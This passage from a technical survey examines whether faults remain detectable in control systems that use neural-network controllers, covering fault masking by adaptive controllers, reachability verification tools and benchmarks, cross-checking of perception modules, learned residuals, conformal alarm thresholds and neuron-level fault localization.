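Much smaller disturbances can hide a fault if they change just as it occurs. Suppose the heater is working and a draught removes 0.25 degrees per step from the room, so the controller settles on a command of 1.25. The heater then fails just as the draught stops and sunshine starts to add 0.25 degrees per step. The room now gains $0.6 \times 1.25 + 0.25 = 1$ degree per step, as before, so neither the temperature nor the command changes. An engineer who expects disturbances of this size has to measure them or accept that some faults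 will go undetected.

Larger commands can also increase a fault's effect, but in a plant made of many connected parts the model is never exact, and its errors may grow with the command too. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) compares the two effects. Larger commands make a fault easier to detect if they increase its effect faster than the alarm threshold, which has to allow for model error, and harder to detect if the threshold grows faster. If the room's heater can be 10% off its rated power even when healthy, a stronger command still makes a 40% loss easier to detect.

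The log must also contain the command the plant received. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that learned controllers seldom replace the old control system completely, and that a simpler controller below the network may alter its commands to keep them within the equipment's limits. If the network outputs 2.27 and the layer below passes on 1.5, a residual based on 2.27 will show 0.77 degrees of missing heat in a room with no fault. In the hotel system, a fixed rule limits valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, and the program records the executed command. Tests still found a version in which 78 of 104 units reported that the network was in control when it was sending no commands.

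With accurate logs and small disturbances, then, an observer may be able to diagnose plant faults without understanding the network at all.

### Memory, learning and several controllers

A network with internal memory $m$ can respond differently to the same reading, depending on what came before. The loop is still a dynamical system, but its state is now the pair $(x, m)$, and a twin-plant test has to track both. The hotel controller uses the last 20 steps, each with 21 measurements and other inputs, a command and a reward, which adds up to 460 numbers for a single valve.

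Controllers that keep learning go further. By the definition in *Adaptive Control* (2024), a controller is adaptive if it uses information collected in real time to improve its own tuning. A fixed controller that merely tolerates changes in the plant is not. In an adaptive network the weights change during operation, so they too become part of the state. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, give an explicit example for a spacecraft. A conventional controller and a network both contribute to the command, and one layer of the network, with weights $W$, adapts by

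$$\dot W = \Gamma\,\delta\,z^{\top} - \gamma W.$$

Here $z$ is the layer's input, $\delta$ is the tracking error traced back to that layer, $\Gamma$ sets the speed of learning, and the last term stops the weights from growing too large. Since the rule is known, the definition of diagnosability applies to the enlarged system. Taheri and colleagues prove that the tracking error stays bounded when actuators lose part of their strength, even if the loss is not diagnosed. They also prove that the bound would be tighter if a separate module estimated the loss.

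Such controllers are designed to compensate for faults, which also hides them. The controller in *Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) increases its gains during a fault until the error is back within a set limit. An alarm at that limit may therefore never go off, but an observer who also logs the gains would see them rise. In *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learned controller adapts to gradual wear in a simulated aircraft fuel system without any fault detection, so on its own it would not alert the crew to the wear.

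Learning can also invalidate a diagnosability proof made before installation. The hotel controller trains each night at 02:00, with up to 10,000 updates, and a new network can take over by morning. Its weights are fixed between updates, so an engineer could in principle repeat the diagnosability test for each new network. If an update makes the controller worse, the computer is still executing it correctly, so the result counts as a fault only if it violates a requirement fixed in advance.

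The same system contains a network that predicts temperatures and learns from every five-minute cycle. Using its prediction error as a residual would be risky. The network started from random weights and learned most of what it needed about a building within a week, so it could presumably also learn to treat a stuck valve as normal. A fixed model of the healthy building doesn't have this problem. Ali and colleagues have so far run the controller only in "shadow" mode, which logs its recommendations without carrying them out, so nobody yet knows how real valve faults would look under its control.

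When several controllers act on one plant, each can compensate for faults in another's equipment. Suppose two identical heaters warm the same room and their controllers have learned to share the work equally. If one heater weakens, both controllers raise their commands together. The residual shows that heat is missing, but it is the same whichever heater has weakened, so the observer can detect the fault but not locate it. If the observer records only one controller, the other acts as an unknown and possibly large disturbance.

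### Measured effects on detection

Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025), in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, measured how much the choice of controller matters. They simulated a simple linear system with small bounded disturbances. A mild fault, which changed one coefficient from 1 to 0.99, lasted for ten steps, and a severe one followed. The detector was the same in every case. It kept the set of all models that fitted the recorded states and commands, and raised the alarm when the healthy model was no longer among them. Each of three controllers ran 120 times:

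| | Fixed controller | Adaptive controller | Controller that also seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fault detected | 84.2% | 44.2% | 99.2% |
| Average steps to detection, when detected | 5.92 | 6.34 | 3.92 |
| Severe fault detected | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Average steps to detection, when detected | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.33 |

The adaptive controller adjusted its model to the faulty system and then needed only small commands, which gave the detector little information about the fault. Recording the commands is therefore not enough if they are too small to reveal the fault. Daniels and colleagues say that stronger excitation would have improved the detection rate under the adaptive controller but worsened control.

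Riano-Rios, Nehma and Tiwari (2025), in *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection*, found that a controller can point a satellite accurately without identifying which of its wheels have failed. They simulated a satellite that turns using four spinning wheels, one of them dead. Their adaptive controller pointed the satellite accurately whether or not it stored past data to estimate each wheel's health. Without the stored data, its estimates never converged to the true values, and in a similar test with six wheels, it kept sending commands to two dead ones. With the stored data, it identified the dead wheels, but only after about 1,500 seconds, when the satellite had changed direction often enough to provide the evidence.

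Neither experiment used a neural network. In *Generative Adversarial Network Based Autoencoder*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Vrabie (2018) used one as the fault detector, rather than the controller, for a building's energy system. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples of normal and faulty operation performed poorly, which they attribute to feedback. The detector did better when trained on normal data and artificial abnormal data.

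A learned controller can also make faults easier to detect, if its training rewards that. In *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024) trained one on a simulated system of three water tanks whose pumps could lose strength. The reward increased with how accurately a separate program could estimate the loss. Over 10,000 test runs, the expected squared error of the estimate was about 63% lower than with a conventional controller that added random variations to its commands. But the learned controller let the water levels stray outside their permitted range in about 12% of steps, close to the 15% that its training allowed. The conventional controller almost never did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looser control rather than from better-chosen commands.

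## Can diagnosability be proved with a neural network in the loop?

Diagnosability can in principle be proved with a neural network in the loop. Existing tools can enclose all possible behaviors of a plant controlled by a small trained network over a few dozen control steps. A diagnosability proof could apply the same computation to a faulty and a healthy copy of the loop. A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no published proof of this kind, though it may have missed one. The main difficulties are that the enclosures are loose and the proof must cover every state in which the fault could occur.

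### Computing what the loop can reach

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the scheme that most tools follow. The tool begins with a set that contains every possible starting state. At each control step it does the following:

1. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give for the states in the current set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through under those commands.
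3. Take the states possible at the end of the step as the starting set for the next step.

No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set for every nonlinear system, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe. If it contains one, the system may still be safe, because it may be unable to reach that state.

The excess can grow quickly. The heated room from the previous section is $x$ degrees warmer than the air outside and follows $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + u(k)$ when healthy. If a network has learned the rule $u = 10 - 0.9x$, the two terms in $x$ cancel, and a room that starts between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees is at exactly 10 degrees after one step. A tool that keeps only ranges misses the cancellation. It calculates that $0.9x$ is between 8.91 and 9.09 and that $u$ is between 0.91 and 1.09, and adds the ranges to get 9.82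 to 10.18. The calculated range widens by a factor of 1.8 at every step, and after ten steps it runs from about −26 to 46 degrees.

POLAR-Express avoids much of this by carrying a Taylor model through the network layer by layer. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. In the room example, the terms would cancel in the polynomial. Taylor models take more computation than plain ranges, but they can handle larger starting sets and longer periods.

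### Turning the network into a hybrid system

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, convert the network into a hybrid system, so that tools made for hybrid systems can analyse the whole loop. Their method suits networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs. The derivative of this function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. If $g(t) = \sigma(tz)$, it follows that

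$$\dot g = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = \tfrac12, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

A tool that follows this differential equation from $t=0$ to $t=1$ therefore arrives at the neuron's output. The time $t$ is artificial, and the plant stands still while it runs. The conversion works as follows:

1. Each hidden layer becomes a mode, in which the equations of all its neurons run side by side for one unit of artificial time.
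2. At the switch to the next mode, the system computes the next layer's weighted sums from the outputs it has just obtained, and resets every $g$ to ½.
3. In the last mode, one more weighted sum gives the command.

The converted network gives exactly the same commands as the original. The looseness in the reachable set comes only from Flow*, the tool that computes it.

Ivanov and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They tried to prove that the car would reach the top with a score of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Because the network behaves very differently depending on where the car starts, they split this range into 13 pieces. They proved the property for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof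 failed for the leftmost piece, and a simulation from −0.6 gave a score of 88, which showed that the property was false there.

Their other case was a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables. They proved that it stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps, from any point in a starting area 10 centimetres square. Checking the 16 pieces of this area took seven and a half hours in total.

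### What current tools can handle

A yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools of this kind on the same hardware. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools applied to 12 benchmarks. In July 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published results for four of these tools on the same benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants have between 2 and 12 state variables. Some of the 2026 results are as follows:

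| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | three tools, in 0.6 to 4 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | all four tools, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 30 | two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | two tools, in 33 and 3,466 s |
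| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | one tool, for a smaller starting set |

The cart-pole problem is the only benchmark with more than 50 control steps. The tool CORA solved it after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves under 3% of the volume. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in six variables, which is $10^{-12}$ of the volume. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable while CORA's reachable set exploded. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of position.

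The tools solved almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, and the main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

How a network was trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool does. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and about 2 seconds on the robust one. Engineers who plan to prove something about a controller should therefore take the proof into account when training it.

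The model must also match how the controller runs. The tool immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but in the benchmarks the command is updated at fixed intervals. Under continuous updates, immrax found a violation in the single pendulum, while the other three tools had proved the pendulum safe with fixed intervals. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

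### From one copy to two

All these proofs concern single runs. For diagnosability, let $f$ be the healthy plant, $f_F$ the faulty one, $h$ the sensors and $\pi_\theta$ the network. The two copies of the loop are

$$x_{i+1} = f_F\big(x_i, \pi_\theta(h(x_i))\big), \qquad \hat x_{i+1} = f\big(\hat x_i, \pi_\theta(h(\hat x_i))\big).$$

Let $R$ be a set that contains every state the healthy loop can ever be in. An observer who can distinguish outputs more than $\delta$ apart is certain to detect the fault within $K$ steps if

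$$(\forall x_0 \in R)\,(\forall \hat x_0 \in R)\,(\exists i \le K)\quad \|h(x_i) - h(\hat x_i)\| > \delta.$$

The faulty copy may start anywhere in $R$, because the fault can occur at any moment. The healthy copy may start from a different state in $R$, because the observer can't determine the exact state. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since it ignores observations from before the fault.

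A proof therefore needs a suitable set $R$ first. The competition's starting sets are much too small. In the cruise-control benchmark, the rear car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, but a sensor can fail at any speed. A set that the healthy loop never leaves would serve as $R$, but Wang and colleagues say such sets are still hard to compute for plants with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics. Once $R$ is known, the remaining computation covers only $K$ steps, which the tools can already handle if $K$ is below 50.

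Loose bounds are a bigger problem with two copies because the errors add up. If a tool's bounds on each copy's output are off by up to 0.4 degrees, its bounds on the difference between the two outputs can be off by up to 0.8 degrees.

In the heated room, suppose the heater again drops to 60% of its power, so the faulty room follows $x(k+1) = 0.36\,x(k) + 6$. With the same thermometer as before, $\delta$ is 0.6. If both copies start between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees, the gap is at least 0.61 degrees after four steps, so the fault is diagnosable with $K = 4$. A tool that keeps only a range of temperatures for each copy can't prove this. After two steps it can guarantee a gap of only 0.01 degrees, and from the third step on, the two ranges overlap.

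The overlap doesn't show that the fault is undiagnosable, because two oversized sets can overlap even when the true sets are far apart. A gap between the oversized sets does guarantee at least as large a gap between the true ones. To prove that $K$ steps are not enough, the engineer again needs an actual pair of matching runs. Since simulations contain rounding errors, CORA already checks any violation it finds by computing a reachable set around the simulated run, and the same check would work for a pair.

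Splitting the starting set into boxes reduces the looseness, but using two copies squares the number of boxes. The quadrotor's 1,024 boxes would become about a million pairs. If each pair took as long as one box took CROWN-Reach, the computation would last 41 days.

Because the copies don't influence each other, the engineer can use a method that takes less computation. The engineer computes the reachable sets for 1,024 faulty boxes and 1,024 healthy ones, then checks for each pair whether the outputs separate at some step. The million checks are simple comparisons. However, this method can't narrow down the states using the fact that the outputs have matched so far, so it may need smaller boxes.

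### Using the recorded commands

If the observer records the commands, one copy of the loop may be enough. The previous section's alarm for the weak heater works with any controller whose commands average more than 1.5 over two steps. We then only need to prove that the network's two-step average eventually exceeds 1.5 in the faulty room.

This is an ordinary reachability problem. From any start between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees, the third and fourth commands after the fault average at least 1.505, so the alarm comes within four steps. The margin is small, and the tool would again have to track how the command depends on the temperature.

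Assuming that the network could give any command would be too cautious here. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes some methods that make a similar simplification, assuming that the network could give its most extreme outputs in every state. In the room, those outputs might include a command of zero, which switches the heater off, and a heater that is off behaves the same whether or not it is faulty. The proof therefore has to establish that the network turns the heater on enough to reveal the fault.

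### Certificates and finite models

A barrier certificate would avoid following sets step by step, and it covers faults that occur at any time. But the sum-of-squares method for finding one requires polynomials, and the usual networks are not polynomials. Many use the function $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU. An engineer can describe its output $v$ exactly by polynomial conditions:

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v\,(v - z) = 0.$$

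In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Onder and Wahby (2025) use sets defined by polynomial conditions to verify stability. They note that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has only one neuron. For diagnosability, the conditions would add a variable for every neuron in each copy of the network.

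Verisig's conversion would work for sigmoid networks because it produces polynomial differential equations. But two copies of the Mountain Car loop would require 64 variables for the neurons and four for the cars. A quadratic certificate would then have over 2,400 coefficients for each mode, compared with 231 for the ten-room system discussed earlier.

The guess-and-check method for finding certificates doesn't require polynomials. Guessing only requires running the network at sample points. Checking is harder, because a solver has to analyze the network and the plant together. Ivanov and colleagues say that existing solvers can handle ReLU networks with several layers of a few hundred neurons, but generally not in combination with a nonlinear plant. The most promising case is therefore a ReLU network that controls a linear plant in discrete time, with a piecewise linear certificate.

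An engineer can also replace the loop with a finite automaton. They divide the states into cells, bound the network's commands over each cell, and list every cell the plant could enter next. As with the simpler models above, a proof of diagnosability for the automaton also holds for the loop.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that finite models allow reasoning about runs of unlimited length. It studies an aircraft taxiing under the control of an image-processing network. It reports a promising region in which verification works, but also some questions about the network that are hard for the best current tools.

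The number of cells limits this approach, as it does the grid for heated rooms. With 100 cells per variable, a pendulum has 10,000 cells, but the quadrotor would have $10^{24}$. For plants of moderate size, an engineer could use the finite model with coarse cells to find the set $R$, and then compute reachable sets instead for the $K$ steps after the fault.

### Bounding the state while the system runs

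An interval observer computes lower and upper bounds on each state variable as the system runs and raises an alarm if a measurement falls outside the predicted interval. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) designs one for control loops that contain a neural network.

To bound the network's output, the observer passes two sets of numbers through each layer. Let $W^+$ contain the layer's positive weights and $W^-$ its negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs lie between $\underline z$ and $\bar z$, the outputs lie between

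$$\varphi(W^+\underline z + W^-\bar z + b) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(W^+\bar z + W^-\underline z + b),$$

where $b$ contains the layer's constants and $\varphi$ is the neurons' function, which must never decrease. This is a method that keeps only ranges, so it is as loose as the one that failed in the heated room. But the observer receives new measurements at every step, which can stop the looseness from building up. It is also fast enough to run on board. By contrast, Lan cites a case in which verifying certain properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours.

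Lan tested the observer in a simulation of two cars. A network with 20 hidden neurons controls the rear car, and the front car sends its position, velocity and acceleration by radio every 0.05 seconds. The test added constant errors to this data:

| Faulty signal | Errors detected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | none |
| Velocity | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Acceleration | none | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² |

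This pattern arises because the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 3 m/s². Between two readings, its velocity can therefore rise by at most 0.1 m/s or fall by at most 0.15 m/s. If the car is holding its speed, a sudden error of 0.09 m/s looks like ordinary acceleration, but an error of 0.12 m/s is too large to be mistaken for it. For acceleration, the observer's interval always covered the full range from −3 to 2 m/s², so even the largest errors stayed inside it.

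The same reasoning guarantees that, if the model and its bounds are correct, the true value always lies inside the interval, so a healthy sensor causes no false alarm. A sudden error larger than the interval's width plus a small allowance for noise must push the reading outside. The observer is therefore certain to detect sudden velocity errors above about 0.25 m/s in one step. For acceleration, the threshold is 5 m/s², which is larger than every error in the test.

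The test is weak evidence about networks, however. All three faulty signals describe the front car, which the network doesn't drive, so the bounds on the network's output did not help detect the errors.

The guarantee also doesn't cover slow drifts, because this observer follows them, as the one for the cooled vessel did. With the gains Lan used, each prediction starts from the latest reading, so while the front car holds its speed, a position error that grows by a millimetre per step would always stay inside the interval. The error would reach 1.2 metres within a minute without raising an alarm.

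## What can be guaranteed without an exact model of the learned component?

Without an exact model of a learned component, an engineer can still obtain two useful guarantees. The engineer can identify failed units from the checks that units run on one another, provided that few fail at once, and can keep a monitor's false alarms below a chosen rate. Neither guarantee is diagnosability in the 1995 sense, which requires that every fault in the model is diagnosed within a bounded delay.

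The proofs in the previous section require the network's weights and a description of every input it could receive. Nobody can write such a description for a network that reads camera images of streets.

### Units that test one another

In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien asked how a computer with several processors could identify the faulty ones. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes the model, in which each processor tests some of the others and reports "pass" or "fail". A healthy processor always reports correctly, while a faulty one may report anything. A program outside the system must identify the faulty processors from these reports. The system is $t$-diagnosable if the program can always do this when at most $t$ processors are faulty.

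Suppose five units all test each other and at most two are faulty. The program looks for three units that all pass one another. Such a group exists, because at least three units are healthy. Any such group contains a healthy unit, because only two can be faulty. That unit's reports are correct, so the other two are healthy, and the group's reports on the remaining two units are correct.

This reasoning fails with three faulty units, because they may pass each other and fail the two healthy ones. Three healthy units and two faulty ones could produce exactly the same reports, so the program then identifies the wrong units as faulty, and the mistake can't be detected from the reports.

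The number of tests matters too. If each of the five units tests only the next one in a ring, the program can identify one fault but not two. When units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 1 may pass unit 2, and unit 2 may pass unit 3. The reports are then the same as if only unit 1 had failed. Hakimi and Amin gave the exact conditions in 1974. A system of $n$ units is $t$-diagnosable if and only if:

1. $n \ge 2t+1$.
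2. At least $t$ other units test each unit.
3. For every $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, any group of $n-2t+p$ units tests more than $p$ units outside the group.

### From processors to perception modules

Processors that all do the same calculation can be checked by comparing their results. The modules of a self-driving car's perception system produce different kinds of output, so Antonante and colleagues use consistency checks instead. For example, a module that estimates motion from camera images can reject an image that is too dark, and a map can show that a position estimated from satellite signals lies in water.

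The example is a system of 11 modules that works out where a car is. At least two modules test each module, but the system can identify only one fault. The third condition fails for $t = 2$ because eight of the modules together test only one of the other three.

Tests can also compare outputs from different moments. In the same example, three modules update 100 times a second, and one round of tests among them can identify one fault. Adding tests that link three successive rounds raises the limit to three faults. But this limit counts each module separately in each round, so one module that fails in all three rounds counts as three faults. The extra tests therefore help mainly with brief failures.

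Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the idea to Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, in a driving simulator. They count any wrong output as a failure, even if the network ran correctly. They monitored four modules: neural networks that detect obstacles in camera images and in laser scans (lidar), a radar detector, and a module that fuses the three results. Each module's output can contain the wrong obstacles, misplace one by more than 2.5 metres, or give one the wrong class. These three failure modes per output, plus one for each module itself, make 16 in total. Eighteen tests compare the outputs in pairs.

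How many failures the system can identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

| When a test compares two outputs | Active failure modes it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever either output is wrong | up to 5 |
| It fails if exactly one is wrong, but may pass if both are | up to 3 |
| It may pass even if only one is wrong | none |

These numbers are less impressive than they look because the limit of three active failure modes covers only one faulty module at a time. A wrong output also counts as a failure of its module, so one faulty detector has at least two active failure modes and two have at least four. With four units, the 1967 model also covers only one faulty unit at a time.

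### How well the cross-checks worked

Antonante and colleagues compared several ways of working back from the test results to the failures. One looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. It makes the weakest assumption about the tests, so none of the guarantees above applies to it. Another, a factor graph, looks for the most likely set of failures. It assumes that a test passes with probability

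$$\prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if failure $i$ is active and 0 if not, $p_{d,i}$ is the chance that the test detects failure $i$, and $p_{a,i}$ is the chance of a false alarm. The program learns these probabilities from labelled examples. They also trained graph neural networks to predict the failures directly, and tried two simple rules. On 165 test cases, the results were as follows:

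| Method | Failure modes judged correctly | Cases in which it was right about whether anything had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less trusted module in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything in each failed test | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was the most accurate at identifying failures, but only by about one percentage point over a rule that ranks the modules by trustworthiness. It was worse at detecting that something had failed, because it can treat a single failed test as a false alarm. A simple rule would work better for a car that only needs to detect when to slow down.

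To predict performance on future cases, Antonante and colleagues prove a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected mistakes per case} \;\le\; \text{average mistakes on } N \text{ cases} \;+\; F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $F$ is the number of failure modes. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per case. For $F = 16$, $N = 165$ and 95% confidence, the second term adds 1.7, so the bound is 2.8 mistakes. The bound holds for any method of identification, including a neural network, but the cases must be independent and the method must not have trained on them. Samples taken every 0.3 seconds in a few simulated scenes are hardly independent.

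The bound limits only the average number of mistakes per case, so the limit the paper derives from it for single cases does not follow. For example, a monitor that makes no mistakes in 95% of cases but is wrong about all 16 failure modes in the other 5% averages only 0.8 mistakes per case.

In a further simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera network didn't, so a test failed and the monitor raised the alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The monitor only gives a warning, so another system would have to apply the brakes.

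### Why this is not detection within a delay

The 1995 definition concerns the evidence that builds up as a system runs. The 1967 model has no dynamics and covers only how many simultaneous faults can be identified from one set of test results. If its assumptions hold, the faults can be identified as soon as the tests have run, which happened every 0.3 seconds in the Apollo experiments.

Mutual testing identifies wrong outputs as they occur, but it doesn't limit how long a flaw can stay hidden before then. For example, a neural network that processes camera images but can't recognise deer has that flaw from the day its training ends. The tests can reveal it only when a deer appears and the network's output is wrong.

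### When networks fail together

Mutual testing relies on the limit $t$, and networks trained on similar data can easily exceed it. For example, Antonante and colleagues describe two classifiers that assign the same wrong label, so comparing them reveals no fault. Similarly, in the deer simulation, the deer was outside the radar's field of view for a few metres, and both the camera and lidar networks missed it. Every test passed and the alarm stopped, although the car was still heading for the deer.

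The factor graph's formula is wrong when two networks make the same error. If a test that compares their outputs detects each network's failure with probability 0.9, the formula gives the test a 99% chance of failing when both failures are active. That is reasonable if the two errors are unrelated, but if both networks miss the same animal, their outputs agree and the test passes.

Shared errors can also matter far more than independent ones. Suppose each of five networks is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong together on about one input in 100,000. If the same three networks share a weakness that makes them all wrong on one input in 1,000, this happens about a hundred times as often, and the monitor may then diagnose the two correct networks as faulty. Adding more networks trained on the same data does not fix this. A sensor that works on a different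 physical principle is more useful, like the radar that first detected the deer.

### Residuals computed by neural networks

Many plants have no second sensor to check a measurement against. In those plants, a neural network trained on healthy operation can predict one measurement from the others, which gives a residual without requiring the plant's equations.

Mohammadi and colleagues, as noted earlier, use several networks for each residual. Network $m$ gives a prediction $\hat\mu_m$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma_m^2$ of the noise variance. With $M$ networks and an average prediction $\hat\mu$, the total variance is

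$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat\mu_m-\hat\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the expected noise. The second measures how much the networks disagree and is used to detect unfamiliar conditions. The alarm threshold is proportional to $\hat\sigma$, so it rises when the signal is expected to be noisy.

They tested this on a simulation of two water tanks, a truck's exhaust-cleaning system with deliberately clogged parts, and the air path of a petrol engine on a test bench. They compared it with a monitor that had a fixed threshold and no check for unfamiliar conditions:

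| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, full method | Faulty samples missed, fixed threshold | Faulty samples missed, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Engine air path | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The full method cut false alarms by more than two thirds on every system but missed more faulty samples. A fault often pushes the signals outside the range of the training data, so the monitor reports unfamiliar conditions instead of raising an alarm. Later samples may still reveal the fault, but the study doesn't emphasise detection times.

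The truck example also shows how unreliable a nominal false-alarm rate can be. Mohammadi and colleagues set the fixed thresholds to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the training data, but the rate on new healthy data was 15%. Some increase was to be expected, because an alarm from any one of several residuals counts as a false alarm.

Learned residuals can also respond to the wrong faults. In the water tanks, one residual kept reacting to a blockage that should not have affected it according to the structural analysis. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the network had learned a statistical correlation between signals instead of the physical relationship. So a structural proof that two faults are distinguishable may not hold once a network replaces the equations.

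### A threshold with a proven false-alarm rate

Many thresholds are rules of thumb. For example, Steude and colleagues suggest marking a subsystem as abnormal if its residual is more than two standard deviations above the mean for healthy data not used to train the network. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of healthy readings exceed this threshold. For other distributions, the share can be as high as 20%.

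A conformal threshold gives a guarantee for any distribution. The engineer records 99 healthy runs not used in training, gives each a score, such as its largest residual, and uses the 95th smallest score as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm if a new run scores above the threshold.

The proof only requires counting. If the new run is healthy and resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or less if some scores are equal. In general, with $n$ calibration runs and a permitted rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

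$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, the engineer needs more runs. A 5% rate requires at least 19 runs, a 1% rate at least 99 and a 0.1% rate at least 999.

The guarantee holds however complicated the network is, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. But the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have recorded. About one in 20 sets of 99 runs gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 9%. The rate also applies to whole runs, because readings taken a second apart are too similar to count as separate runs.

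The assumption that new runs resemble the old ones easily fails. A worn pump, a cold winter or a new controller can change the healthy residuals. A controller that retrains every night, like the one for hotel valves, could make the previous day's calibration runs obsolete.

The main limitation is that the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. A monitor that ignored the plant and drew a random number as its score would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect only 5% of faulty runs. To limit missed faults, the engineer also needs faulty runs. If a monitor detects a fault in all of 59 independent test runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such runs. This test requires producing the fault 59 times, and the result covers only that kind of fault under similar conditions.

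### Finding the faulty part of a controller

Once a monitor has traced bad behaviour to a neural-network controller, the next task is to find which part of the network to repair. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, look for individual neurons. A single command from a controller is seldom clearly right or wrong, so they judge whole runs by a requirement on the plant, such as a safe distance between two cars. Their method, Tactical, works as follows:

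1. Run a set of tests and record the output of every neuron.
2. For each failed test, keep only the part before the violation began.
3. Decide for each test whether each neuron was active. In the most successful version, a neuron counts as active if its output rises by more than a set amount within a short time.
4. Give each neuron a score that is high if it was active in many failed tests and few passed ones.

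Tarantula, the best of the scoring formulas tried, comes from ordinary software debugging. It gives each neuron a score of $q_f/(q_f+q_p)$, where $q_f$ is the share of failed tests in which the neuron was active and $q_p$ is the share of passed tests in which it was active. A neuron active in 90% of the failed tests and 10% of the passed ones scores 0.9.

Lyu and colleagues began with networks that passed all 100 tests for each requirement. These networks controlled a car's speed, an engine's fuel supply, a water tank and a steam condenser. The researchers created faults by replacing one to three weights with random values from the network's own range. They kept the 3,504 altered networks that passed between 10% and 90% of the tests, using 716 to tune the method and 2,788 to evaluate it.

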